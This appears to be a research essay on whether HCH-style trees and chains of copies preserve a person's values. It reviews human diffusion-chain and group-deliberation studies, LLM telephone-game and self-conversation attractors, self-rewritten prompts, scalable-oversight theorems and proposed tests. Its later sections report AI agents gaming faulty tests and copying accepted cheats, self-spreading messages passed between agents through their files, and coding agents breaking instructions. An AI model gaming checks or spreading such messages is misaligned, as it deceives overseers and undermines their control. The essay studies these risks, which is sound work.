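Rohin Shah defended the approach partly by noting that he had predicted the result. Before anyone played, he estimated that one hard puzzle would take more than 1,500 ten-minute turns, if the relay solved it at all. He also guessed that on an easier puzzle the fifth player might ignore the first four and solve it alone. He would have been more optimistic about 30-minute turns. So a failure after seven turns, or even 41, gave him little reason to change his mind about a tree of a billion copies.

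Like Wei Dai, Shah expected copies of one person to work together better than strangers. He also argued that once someone had designed a careful way of working, every copy could use it without extra effort. Wentworth accepted the point about shared procedures, but replied that researchers should then be testing such procedures on people now. He was less impressed by the size of the tree, because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

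Another defender argued that Ought had deliberately chosen very hard tasks, so failure showed little, although success would have been strong evidence that the method could work. This is a fair account of the strategy, but it also means that the experiments provide only weak support for HCH.

A reader of *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, a short summary of the film-review study, later asked what had happened to the follow-up experiments. By August 2022, Ought was building a research assistant called Elicit. In Ought's *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session that month, its staff said that when an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or they had picked the wrong task. They called their findings "brittle" and considered them unlikely to hold up in real use.

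These experiments don't directly test whether Hugh's values would survive. The programmers and the film judges all wanted the right answer, and an outsider could check whether they had found it. But the experiments do show that short turns make it hard to notice an inherited mistake, and a mistake about how much a promise matters should be at least as hard to notice.

### What changes along a chain?

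Psychologists have studied longer chains with simpler messages. *Iterated Learning*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, traces this research to Frederic Bartlett. In 1932 he described experiments in which each person reproduced the previous person's version of a picture or story from memory. Bartlett thought the versions drifted towards what people expected, but people's expectations about such complicated material were hard to measure.

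In 2007, Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky reported a cleaner test of the theorem that a chain of learners ends up at their shared prior. They arranged 288 students in 32 chains of nine. In training, each student saw a horizontal bar, guessed the height of a matching vertical bar, and then saw the correct height. After 50 rounds, the student made 50 more guesses without being told the answers. Those guesses became the training for the next student, who didn't know where they came from.

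The first student in each chain learned one of four patterns: wider bars went with taller ones, wider bars went with shorter ones, the heights followed a U-shaped curve, or the pairs were random. By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on "wider means taller", most of them within a few students. Three had settled on the opposite rule, and one hadn't settled. Even in chains that began with random pairs, students produced a straight-line rule that wasn't in the original data.

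This result fits the theory well, but the experiment differs from a relay of Hugh's copies in one respect. The students could pass on only the heights of bars, while a copy can write that a case is unusual and explain why. Still, the original pattern disappeared in most of the chains that hadn't started with the favoured pattern, even though the students had no stake in the answer and no reason to distort it. If Hugh's copies pass on examples of how to treat promises without explaining them, they may lose an unusual rule just as quickly.

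In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Moussaid, Brighton and Gaissmaier studied how information about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety is controversial, changed as people passed it on. The first person in each chain read about its benefits and harms, then talked to a second person, who talked to a third, and so on. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and different chains ended up telling different stories. People passed on their sense of danger better than the details, because they adjusted the message to fit their existing views, and this influenced the next person. In computer simulations of this process, small biases became extreme even when the original message contradicted them.

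The same thing could happen to Hugh's worry about his mother's falls. One copy writes that she has fallen twice in three years, the next that she falls regularly, and a third that it isn't safe to leave her alone. By then the number of falls is missing from the notes, and each reader is more frightened than the last. But Hugh's copies have one advantage over the people in these chains, because they all remember the falls.

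A later experiment tested whether rereading the original information would help. Its chains began with balanced information about topics such as food additives and nuclear power. The messages became more negative as people passed them on, especially on the topic that people dreaded more. Showing some participants the original text again didn't reduce this negative bias, though participants who already knew more about the topic were less affected.

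This result weakens the case for protecting Hugh's values by having copies reread his first statement. Rereading worked well in the two-view example because a copy who reread the statement also put the latest notes aside. The participants saw both the original and the alarming message, and the alarming message still influenced them more. It may be safer to give some copies only the original statement and compare their answers with those of copies who have read the notes.

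### Do groups become more extreme?

People in a discussion can object and ask questions, so a group might correct errors that a chain would pass on. This seems to depend on who is in the group and how they talk.

For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, met in small groups with others from their own city. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative. Members of each group also agreed with one another more, even when they gave their opinions anonymously, so they weren't only hiding their doubts from the group.

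"America in One Room", a deliberative poll held in 2019, had nearly the opposite result. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of people read balanced material, talk in small moderated groups and question experts. More than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend discussing five political issues in this way. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared them with a control group who did not take part. Republicans and Democrats who took part moved closer together on many of the policies that had divided them most, and came to dislike each other less.

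Unlike the other event, the deliberative poll had mixed groups, balanced reading and moderators, and it didn't ask each group for a joint verdict. A Finnish experiment, *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2015), helps separate the effects of these differences. It grouped people with similar views on immigration, but gave them moderators and rules for discussion. The groups didn't become more extreme, and people who had started out opposed to immigration became more tolerant. Like-minded groups can therefore avoid polarizing if their discussions are well organised.

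Hugh's tree would be an extreme version of the Boulder groups, since everyone in it starts with exactly the same opinions. One common explanation of polarization is that people in a like-minded group hear new arguments for what they already believe. This can't happen to Hugh's copies at first, because they all know the same arguments, but they will find new ones as they work separately. If Hugh leans slightly towards total happiness, most of the new arguments will probably point that way. Another explanation is that people become more confident when others agree with them. This should affect the copies strongly unless they remember that agreement from another Hugh is hardly independent evidence.

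HCH could use most of the methods of a deliberative poll. Hugh could give every copy the same balanced summary, ask some of them to defend his promise as well as they can, and collect their views separately before they read one another's. But he can't include a mix of people, as a poll does, without bringing in other people's values.

### Are groups more utilitarian?

Groups may also push moral judgments in a particular direction. In *Many Heads Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) gave people dilemmas in which somebody breaks a moral rule to benefit the greatest number. Participants judged each case alone, then agreed on an answer in groups of four or five, then judged it alone again. The groups were more willing to accept breaking the rule than their members were on average when judging alone, both before and after the discussion.

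In a second, online experiment, the groups were again more utilitarian, and participants were less anxious during and after the discussion. Keshmirian and colleagues think the groups probably accepted more rule-breaking because deciding together is less stressful.

Hugh worried about this kind of shift when his tree's answer was that only total happiness matters. If guilt had been clouding his judgment, the calmer answer may be better. But his guilt about breaking a promise may also be part of how he recognises that promises matter, and if so, a process that removes the guilt also removes some of his values. The participants partly returned to their earlier views once they were alone, which suggests that Hugh should reconsider the tree's answer by himself before he signs his will.

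The original version of HCH has no group discussion, so the effect might not appear there. The long conversations in strong HCH are more like the experiment. Even in the original version, a copy who answers one small sub-question may feel little responsibility for what happens to Hugh's friend. This could reduce stress in a similar way, but nobody has tested it.

### Do expertise and reflection remove a shared bias?

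If ordinary people are easily swayed, Hugh could replace himself with somebody trained to think about moral questions. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether this would help by comparing professional philosophers with other academics on two well-known kinds of problem.

One problem offers a choice between two responses to a disease that threatens 600 people. The first will save 200 for certain, and the second has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. People tend to choose the certain option when the question describes lives saved, and the gamble when it describes the same outcomes as deaths. The other problem involves runaway trolleys that will kill several people unless somebody sacrifices one person. People's answers depend partly on which version they see first.

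The philosophers were influenced as much as the other academics. Those who said they were experts on these problems or already had a stable opinion did no better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case or other ways of describing it, but this didn't reduce the effects either.

A pause during a questionnaire is much shorter than the day each copy gets in HCH, so the study doesn't rule out that longer reflection would help. But it shows that people can know about a bias and still have it. Warning Hugh's copies about the word "sentimental" may not be enough to stop it from influencing them. Framing effects are at least easier to detect than a bias that never changes, because Hugh can give the same question to different copies in different words. If copies who read about "breaking a promise"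 answer differently from copies who read about "giving the money to people who need it more", he knows that the wording influences their answers.

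## What happens when language models deliberate in chains and groups?

A language model, unlike a person, is easy to copy and restart. An experimenter can give the same question to a thousand copies of one model, pass notes along a chain of fifty, or repeat a whole run with one word changed. These experiments come closer to HCH than any experiment with people, although they use copies of a trained model instead of copies of Hugh.

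### How close does an imitation have to be?

HCH assumes that each copy does exactly what Hugh would do. Yudkowsky asked how quickly the scheme loses its safety as the copies become less exact, and thought the answer depended on the kind of error. He would expect a model that behaved just like Hugh but was slightly less clever to be about as safe as Hugh. But he thought very little was guaranteed if people knew only that they couldn't tell the model from a person in conversation, because it could still differ from Hugh in any way that people fail to notice.

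He also argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. A program that beats the Go master Shusaku is easier to build than one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. A perfect imitation of Hugh would need all of Hugh's abilities on top of the model's own, so its developers would already have a dangerously powerful system before they could run the first copy. Christiano agreed that nobody can rely on perfect imitation, but he hoped that a smarter overseer could inspect each model's reasoning and that other methods could find situations where a model was likely to behave badly.

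An imitation can also be stable but inaccurate. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes simulated people whose value profiles came from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. A simulated person counted as having drifted if their values over all their conversations differed from their values in the first two. On the stricter of two measures, 1.9 per cent drifted when GPT-4o played the people, and 6.4 per cent with the least stable model, Gemma-4-E4B. Yet some combinations of values that were rare in the survey sample had become more common among the simulated people by the end. Since so few changed after their second conversation, much of this mismatch was probably there from the start.

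Comparing a simulated Hugh's late answers only with his early ones would miss this problem. If the model gives promises slightly less weight than Hugh does, every copy will too, so the values can stay the same throughout the tree and still differ from Hugh's.

### Fifty rounds of the telephone game

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied how a text changes as language models pass it down a chain. They tested six models, all now old. Each chain began with one of 20 texts written by people, which then passed through fifty copies of one model. Depending on the chain's task, each copy rephrased the text it received, wrote a new text inspired by it, or continued it. The researchers ran five chains for each combination of model, task and text, and scored every version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

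Toxicity quickly fell almost to zero, however rude the first text was. Rephrasing mostly preserved positivity, but positivity changed more when the models had more freedom. Some effects appeared only after several steps. When asked to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B at first wrote less toxic versions than Llama3-8B, but by the ninth step its versions were much more toxic. Testing one copy of a model is therefore a poor way to predict how a chain of copies will behave.

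To estimate where a chain was heading, Perez and colleagues compared each text's score at the start, x₀, with its score after 50 steps, x₅₀, and fitted a straight line:

x₅₀ = I + s·x₀.

The end of one chain can serve as the start of another, so the same equation applies repeatedly. If s lies between −1 and 1, the scores approach I/(1 − s), the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. At a strength of 1, the first text does not affect where the chain ends.

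For example, suppose somebody scores texts from 0 to 10 on how strongly they support keeping Hugh's promise and finds that I is 1.4 and s is 0.3. The attractor is then at 2. A text that starts at 9 will score about 4.1 after 50 steps and 2.6 after 100.

Continuing a text produced stronger attractors than taking inspiration from it, and rephrasing produced the weakest. This is a bad sign for HCH, because copies working out what Hugh should do have much more freedom than copies rewording a paragraph. But the method's test for an attractor is very easy to pass, since any slope below 1 counts, and every combination that Perez and colleagues tested passed. A single attractor point also describes some chains badly. With the two Llama models, for instance, the positivity scores ended up in two separate clusters.

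Something similar happens when a model keeps revising one text. According to *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), the edits shrink roughly exponentially, and the text soon settles into a region that the model prefers. If Hugh's copies behaved like this, they would make fewer and fewer changes to a draft of his will. This would show only that the draft suited them, and they might still be wrong.

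### Two copies of Claude in conversation

In May 2025 the AI developer Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's tests, for Claude Opus 4. In one test, two copies of the model talked to each other with little instruction except that they were free to do as they liked. In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, they soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations, they used the word "consciousness" an average of about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

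Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had emerged without intentional training. Even in automated safety tests that gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13 per cent of interactions reached this state within 50 turns.

Steiner's worry about copies of one person fits this case well. Each copy answered every warm remark with another, and none had different tastes that might have led it to change the subject. Steiner also suggested that copies might do worse than a person because they feel obliged to keep producing answers. When Anthropic let the models end the conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual part began. Hugh could give his copies the same option, although a copy who stops early may leave Hugh's question unanswered.

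### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models write their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt, drafted a new one and tried it out in test conversations. It then either adopted the new version, leaving a message for its successor, or declared that it had finished. In some runs the model had no assigned goal, in others it had to make itself happier, and in the rest it had to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. Each model did three runs of each kind, for 54 runs in all, usually with a limit of 20 versions.

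For every model, clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs, generally from the first version onwards. No model adopted deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power as a value. But Stroganov tracked groups of words related to honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty, and in 22 of the 54 runs at least one group disappeared from a later version of the prompt.

Some values disappeared because the model was shortening its prompt. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut a 269-word prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The prompt no longer mentioned helpfulness or uncertainty, but in the model's own tests it did as well as a 50-word version. A value can drop out of the instructions and still affect the model's behaviour, because its training has not changed.

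A prompt can also keep changing without affecting the model's behaviour. In a run that Stroganov extended to 101 versions, GPT-4o never decided that it had finished. It kept the prompt's value words but replaced much of the other vocabulary at every step, and described the changes as major advances. Stroganov checked a sample of these revisions by generating answers under the old and new prompts, then asking GPT-4o to choose between them without knowing which was which. In all 20 comparisons, its choice flipped when the order of the answers was reversed, so it had no reliable preference for either version. GPT-5.1's revisions did worse, with the newer prompt losing eight of 18 comparisons and winning three.

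The models gave hundreds of explanations for their changes, and none included the possibility that a difference between two test conversations might be due to chance. A relay of Hugh's copies could make the same mistake. If each copy writes that he has understood the promise better than the last one did, the notes will look like a record of steady moral progress, even if the copies would still give Hugh the same advice.

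The goal also affected what the models left out. They mentioned the user in 99 per cent of their prompts on average when they were trying to become better, but in 31 per cent when they were trying to become happier. The new goal directed their attention elsewhere, although they hadn't found an argument that users don't matter. If Hugh asks his copies for the will that would produce the most happiness, they might stop mentioning his friend for the same reason.

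Stroganov measured the models' values as stated in the prompts, which may not match how the models would act. Three runs of each kind are also too few to estimate how often rare changes would happen.

### Ideas that travel through notes

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied messages designed to spread, unlike those of Stroganov's models. Agents met in pairs, exchanged a few messages and then lost all memory of the conversation, so only what was in their files could last, much as in a relay of restarted copies. The first agent had instructions to spread an idea, such as concern for whales, rights for AI systems or the dominance of one country. To make the ideas more contagious, Papadopoulos and colleagues had another model write variations on each message, kept those that spread best, and repeated the process.

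Many messages kept spreading while their meaning changed. One began as a call for AI rights and ended as a general pledge to take other minds seriously. Another began with the importance of American technology, but after several hand-offs it was about the computer's operating system. When agents rephrased an idea, they tended to make it more acceptable to agents like themselves, as the theory of iterated learning predicts.

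The messages that kept their meaning often did so because they included an instruction to copy them word for word. A language model can copy a long message perfectly, so Steiner's expectation that exact sequences would make poor attractors is more reasonable for people than for models. A tree of models might therefore preserve ideas that a chain of people would garble.

Where an agent saved the message also affected how often it spread. In tests with messages that asked for a specific action, agents that had added the message to their standing instructions infected the next agent 55 per cent of the time. Agents that had saved it in another file did so 17 per cent of the time, mostly because they never mentioned it.

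A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, and some warned agents talked infected ones out of passing the message on. This supports Wentworth's guess that a tree of people who expected contagious messages would cope better. The messages also failed to spread on a simulated social network, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found no evidence of very successful spread on a real one. But this kind of warning would probably do less to stop a summary that calls Hugh's promise "sentimental", because the summary contains no request to be copied that an agent could recognise.

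Warnings may not help if an influence is invisible. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention work on subliminal learning, in which one model shifts another's dispositions without either model detecting it. If this happened during distillation, a model could inherit a tendency that people couldn't find even by checking every answer it had learned from, and later rounds of distillation could pass the tendency on in the same way.

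### Who changes their mind in a group?

In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had models discuss disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked 1,000 cases on which commenters had disagreed strongly. Two models first judged each case separately. If they disagreed, they read each other's reasons and judged it again, for up to four rounds.

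GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict, doing so in 3.1 per cent of cases when paired with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6 per cent when paired with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other two models changed theirs in 28 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on their partner. GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed on 464 cases and later agreed on 290 of them. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six cases, so at least 284 of these agreements were on its original verdict.

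A second experiment suggests that GPT-4.1 didn't hold firm because it had better arguments. This time the models answered in turn, so later speakers saw the earlier verdicts before giving their own. GPT-4.1 now conformed strongly to the others, as did Gemini. If good arguments had been the reason for its firmness, speaking second shouldn't have made it so much easier to sway.

GPT-4.1 also put more weight on personal autonomy and direct communication, while the other two models emphasised empathy and constructive dialogue. A group that adopts its most stubborn member's verdict may therefore adopt that member's values too, as happened with the strongly biased learners in the simulations by Navarro and colleagues. Copies of Hugh start out equally stubborn, but a copy who has spent his whole day on an argument may defend it harder than one who has just read it.

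These disagreements also mean that GPT-4.1 and Gemini can't both be accurate imitations of the same person or the same public. Before any discussion, 79 to 85 per cent of GPT-4.1's verdicts were that the person asking was not at fault, compared with 51 or 52 per cent of Gemini's.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen cite a 2025 study by Keshmirian and colleagues, which found that models also reason differently in groups, but not in the same ways as people. So although lower stress may explain why people become more utilitarian in groups, it might not be the cause if a group of models did too.

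### How does cheating spread?

The Reddit cases had no right answers, so it is hard to tell whether a changed verdict was a mistake. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents a rule that made violations clear. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty, so every correct solution failed. Vaid told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. Agents cheated if they wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

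Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using the model gpt-5.6-luna. In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code. The table shows some of the results for that model.

| Situation | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| The record contained only honest work | 4% |
| The record contained an accepted cheat | 94% |
| The record contained a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
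| New problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after seeing an empty record | 32% |
| New problem for a fresh agent with notes from one who had seen an accepted cheat | 39% |

Vaid offers two explanations. The agents may have taken the word "accepted" as permission, and many gave this as their reason. A cheat in the record also showed them how to pass the faulty test, which would explain why many copied a cheat even after a reviewer had rejected it. In a tree of Hugh's copies, using a copy's answer is a way of accepting it. If one copy ignores the promise and Hugh builds on that copy's summary, copies who read it later may conclude that they can ignore the promise too.

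Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning from an honest teammate, only 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. But in another experiment, where the cheat was already recorded as accepted, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning. Hugh's copies should therefore raise objections before anybody uses an answer.

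The cheating doesn't seem to have come from a lasting change in the agents' values. The 39 per cent rate among fresh agents with notes was close to the 32 per cent rate in a comparison group. Vaid also placed single cheaters in networks of 256 agents, where cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour until 30 per cent of agents were doing it. None of the agents in these networks cheated on a second problem. This is good news for the original version of HCH, in which every copy starts fresh, but less reassuring for strong HCH, where a long conversation can carry a bad habit from one question to the next.

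### Human writing or later training?

Language models first learn to predict text, most of it written by people, and developers then train them further to be helpful assistants. A pattern that comes from the human text might also appear in Hugh's copies, but one that comes from the later training is better evidence about the developers' methods than about people.

Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after the later training that makes a model an assistant. The attractors for toxicity and positivity were in much the same places, so this training wasn't the only cause of the move towards polite language. The move may have come from human writing, or from how developers selected texts. The later training also strengthened the pull away from toxicity and shifted the attractors for length and difficulty.

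The subjects of Claude's conversations with itself seem to depend more on training. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of an unofficial summary of later tests by Anthropic, lists what several models talked about over 30 turns. The most common topic was consciousness for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, performativity for Claude Opus 4.6, the conversation itself for Claude Haiku 4.5, and uncertainty for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 7* of the same summary, 55 per cent of Claude Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent discussions that kept circling back on themselves. These models probably learned from much of the same human writing, so the change of subject points to differences in how Anthropic trained them. But the later models still had favourite topics, which suggests that new training can move an attractor without removing it.

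Stroganov's results also suggest that the final values depend on the individual model. Two runs of the same model ended with more similar value words than runs of different models, although the difference was modest (an average overlap of 0.59 compared with 0.48). For each of the five models still available, the values in its final prompts were closer to the values it stated without any rewriting than to those of any other model. Each run started from a trained assistant that already had values, even with an empty prompt.

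It is harder to say why models copy cheats. People also break rules more often when they see others do so, and the models may have learned this from human writing. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Its training may explain this, although the ranking of models can change with the task. In another study Vaid cites, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

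A simulated Hugh could show both kinds of pattern. If developers built him by training an existing assistant to write and reason like Hugh, a long chain of copies might slowly return to the assistant's habits. The first few answers could sound exactly like him, so a short test would not reveal the drift.

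## What tests could settle the question?

Drift may be too slow for a short test to reveal. To rule it out, researchers would need either a proof that covers deliberations of any size or experiments on small deliberations whose results carry over to huge ones, and nobody has either yet.

### Knowing what a simpler computation knows

The best-known attempt at a general condition is universality, the idea that a tree should be better informed than any simpler computation. *Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019) defines this idea.

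The definition first assigns beliefs to both the tree and the computation. An observer finds out what the tree believes by asking it. Other computations may be unable to answer, or may hide what they have worked out, so Christiano allows every reasonable way of inferring their beliefs from what they do. If a chess program is trying to win, for example, an observer can infer from its moves which positions it rates highly.

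The tree can't be closer to the truth on every question, because even a foolish computation sometimes guesses right. Christiano therefore relies on an observer's trust. Let E stand for the observer's expectations, E₁ for the tree's and E₂ for the computation's. From this observer's viewpoint, the tree dominates the computation if, for every bounded quantity X and every simple piece of information Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

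E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

In other words, whatever the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs, their best estimate of X is what they expect the tree's estimate to be. Suppose the tree puts the chance that a care home will close within five years at 10 per cent, while a planner inside the tree acts as if it were 40 per cent. If the tree dominates the planner, Hugh should believe 10 per cent after hearing both figures. The tree is universal if it dominates every computation that is simple enough compared with it. In the discussion under the post, Christiano suggested a possible target, that a version of HCH with budget kn should dominate the same version with budget n, for some constant k above 1.

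A proof of universality would be good protection against hidden plans, but it would provide much less evidence about values. Two trees could have access to all the same facts about Hugh's friend, the promise and the money, and still give them different weight.

Christiano considers a plan that exploits a predictable flaw in the tree's reasoning. A universal tree would know about the flaw, so if it kept reasoning that way, it would in some sense endorse the result. For value drift, though, the original Hugh's endorsement is the one that matters, because a tree might know that the word "sentimental" sways it and no longer mind.

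The definition also depends on the observer. Hugh can call the tree universal only if he already trusts its answers over his own, which he can't do while he is unsure whether its answers still reflect his values. If his values drifted along with the tree's, he would trust it more easily. Christiano calls the definition preliminary, and doubts that any of the systems he considers would be universal if people in them could receive arbitrarily complex messages.

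### The form of a useful theorem

A theorem about values would have to limit how far they can drift. Let D be the distance between Hugh's values and the values guiding the deliberation, counting only changes he would reject if he understood them. (If D counted every change, the best tree would be one that learned nothing.) Suppose each hand-off adds at most δ(m) to this distance, where m is the length of the messages, and checking with the original Hugh removes a share c of the accumulated distance per hand-off. After d hand-offs,

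D ≤ δ(m) × (1 − (1 − c)^d) / c.

If the copies never consult Hugh, the limit is d × δ(m). With values on a scale from 0 to 100 and half a point of drift per hand-off, the limit after a thousand hand-offs is 500 points, which exceeds the whole scale and so rules nothing out. If the copies consult Hugh at every tenth hand-off and he removes half the distance each time, c averages 0.05 and the limit never exceeds 10 points. Consulting him matters much less in a shallow tree, where over nine hand-offs it lowers the limit only from 4.5 points to 3.7.

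The assumptions would be difficult to prove. The value of δ(m) has to hold for the worst message, not just a typical one. Longer messages preserve more of Hugh's exceptions and qualifications but also leave more room for a persuasive argument, so an intermediate length may be safest. The formula also assumes that Hugh corrects the drift when consulted, but he might be persuaded by it instead.

*SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for safeguards on AI systems that improve themselves, states that expected drift over C rounds grows at most in proportion to C if the changes in quality have a consistent direction, and to √C if they average zero. But its proof adds up the sizes of the changes regardless of direction. That total grows in proportion to C even if the changes cancel out, so the proof does not establish the √C limit. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026),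 a survey, cites proofs that idealised agents preserve their goals under certain conditions, but treats long sequences of updates to systems based on language models as an open question.

Research on debate has produced theorems of roughly the form a drift theorem would need. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that a judge can check a long computation with a number of human judgments that doesn't depend on its length, if the result isn't too sensitive to those judgments. They measure sensitivity with a number K. If the probability of every human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than Kδ. In a thousand-step deliberation with a K of 1,000, a bias of a tenth of a percentage point in every judgment could completely change the result. With a K of 5, the same bias would change the probability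 of the final answer by less than half a percentage point. A drift theorem would need a number like K because Hugh's copies share their biases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if human judgment is wrong on some questions.

The judge may also need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a computation with s logic gates, the judge has to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, the other points to a mistake, and the judge checks that gate. This suggests a tree might not have to consult Hugh often. But the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability, so the honest one can always find the mistake, and that the judge checks the gate correctly.

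A post from the UK AI Security Institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), tries to allow for mistaken judges. It assumes that judges are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, though nobody knows which, and lets the opposing debater overwrite up to that share of the judges' answers. A claim that still wins doesn't depend on any small set of human errors. But ε depends on which questions are counted. A judge may be wrong on only 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, while the debaters steer towards those questions. One reader asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. A reply suggested giving some questions to larger and more expert teams, but that would help less with questions of value.

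### The same thinking time at different depths

An experiment with people or copies of a language model could measure some of what these theorems would have to assume. Running it thousands of times is cheaper with models, but results with people are better evidence about human values.

One design varies the depth of a deliberation while keeping total thinking time fixed. Thirty-one turns of equal length can form a tree with two, three or five levels, or a relay with 31 levels. Suppose researchers run 100 deliberations of each shape about a promise like Hugh's and score the final answers from 0 (ignore it) to 100 (keep it whatever the consequences). The participants average 70 before deliberating. The table shows two invented sets of results.

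| Levels | People each person may consult | Average final score, result A | Average final score, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 52 | 69 |
| 3 | 5 | 50 | 68 |
| 5 | 2 | 51 | 66 |
| 31 | 1 | 49 | 40 |

Result A is evidence that hand-offs don't cause the drift, since thirty hand-offs changed the answer no more than one did. Participants moved about 20 points in every shape, so the cause is probably the thinking or something all the shapes share, such as the wording of the question.

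Result B is evidence of drift, because the score falls by about one point per hand-off. But it isn't conclusive, since longer relays might reason better. The researchers should also include factual questions with known answers, and ask the participants whether they accept the change after reading how it came about. If the relays answer more factual questions correctly and 80 per cent of participants accept the change, the relays have probably learned something. If accuracy falls and only 20 per cent accept it, drift is more likely. High accuracy with low acceptance would be especially worrying, because the deliberation would be getting more capable but less faithful to the participants' values.

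If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20, the margin of error on the difference between two of these averages is about 5.5 points. Under result B, a study of only the three shallower shapes would find a difference of at most 3 points, so it could easily miss the drift. The design also can't isolate depth completely, because the person at the top of the two-level tree reads thirty answers, while each person in the relay reads only one set of notes.

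### Different wordings and starting points

A second design would repeat one deliberation a hundred times, with five runs for each combination of five question wordings and four reading orders. If runs with the same wording and order end within five points of one another, but different wordings lead to averages 30 points apart, the wording strongly influences Hugh's supposed conclusion. The researchers should compare decisions as well as stated principles, for example by asking each run to divide £100,000 between Hugh's friend, his children and a charity.

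Some runs should also begin with notes against keeping the promise. If every run started from Hugh's own view, the test would not reveal that the final view depended little on the starting one, as happened in the two-view example. If runs from opposite starting points converge, they may have reached either a good answer or an attractor.

### Checking whether people accept the path

In a third design, researchers show the original participants the path by which the deliberation reached its conclusion and record whether they endorse it. The acceptance rate alone isn't very informative, because people may approve of almost any well-written path. Other participants should therefore read an equally polished path written to justify the opposite conclusion. If 80 per cent accept the real path, their approval is almost worthless as evidence when 75 per cent accept the invented one, but reasonably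 good evidence when only 20 per cent do.

A chain can get worse overall even if each step is approved separately. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that repeatedly replacing a program with versions that score higher on a time-limited test can make its true performance worse. Suppose a program solves two tasks quickly and ten slowly, and the test counts only the quick ones. Its successor solves three quickly and eight slowly, so it passes with a higher score even though it solves eleven tasks instead of twelve. The next solves four quickly and six slowly, and so on. This can happen without anyone cheating. A test with a longer time limit reveals the loss.

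Hugh could lose values in the same way if he has only an hour to judge each change. He may see the benefits of dropping an awkward exception within that hour but need days to remember the reason for the exception. Some participants should therefore have a week to compare the first view directly with the last.

### Planting flawed arguments

In a fourth design, researchers write pairs of arguments, one sound and one flawed, with similar length and style. They place the arguments at the bottom of a tree and record how far up each one gets. They should also record whether later readers catch flaws that earlier readers missed. If every reader stops half of the flawed arguments that reach them, about 6 per cent get past four readers. But if the first reader stops half and each later reader stops only a tenth of those that remain, about 36 per cent get through. The second pattern would suggest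 that the readers share a weakness.

The flawed arguments should push toward several different values. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models with instructions that conflicted with other values. Agents readily broke instructions that opposed strongly held values, such as security and privacy, but resisted pressure to give up those values. Violations also tended to increase as the agents worked. A tree of Hugh's copies might likewise reject every bad argument for keeping promises but accept bad arguments for total happiness, so testing only one kind of argument would be misleading.

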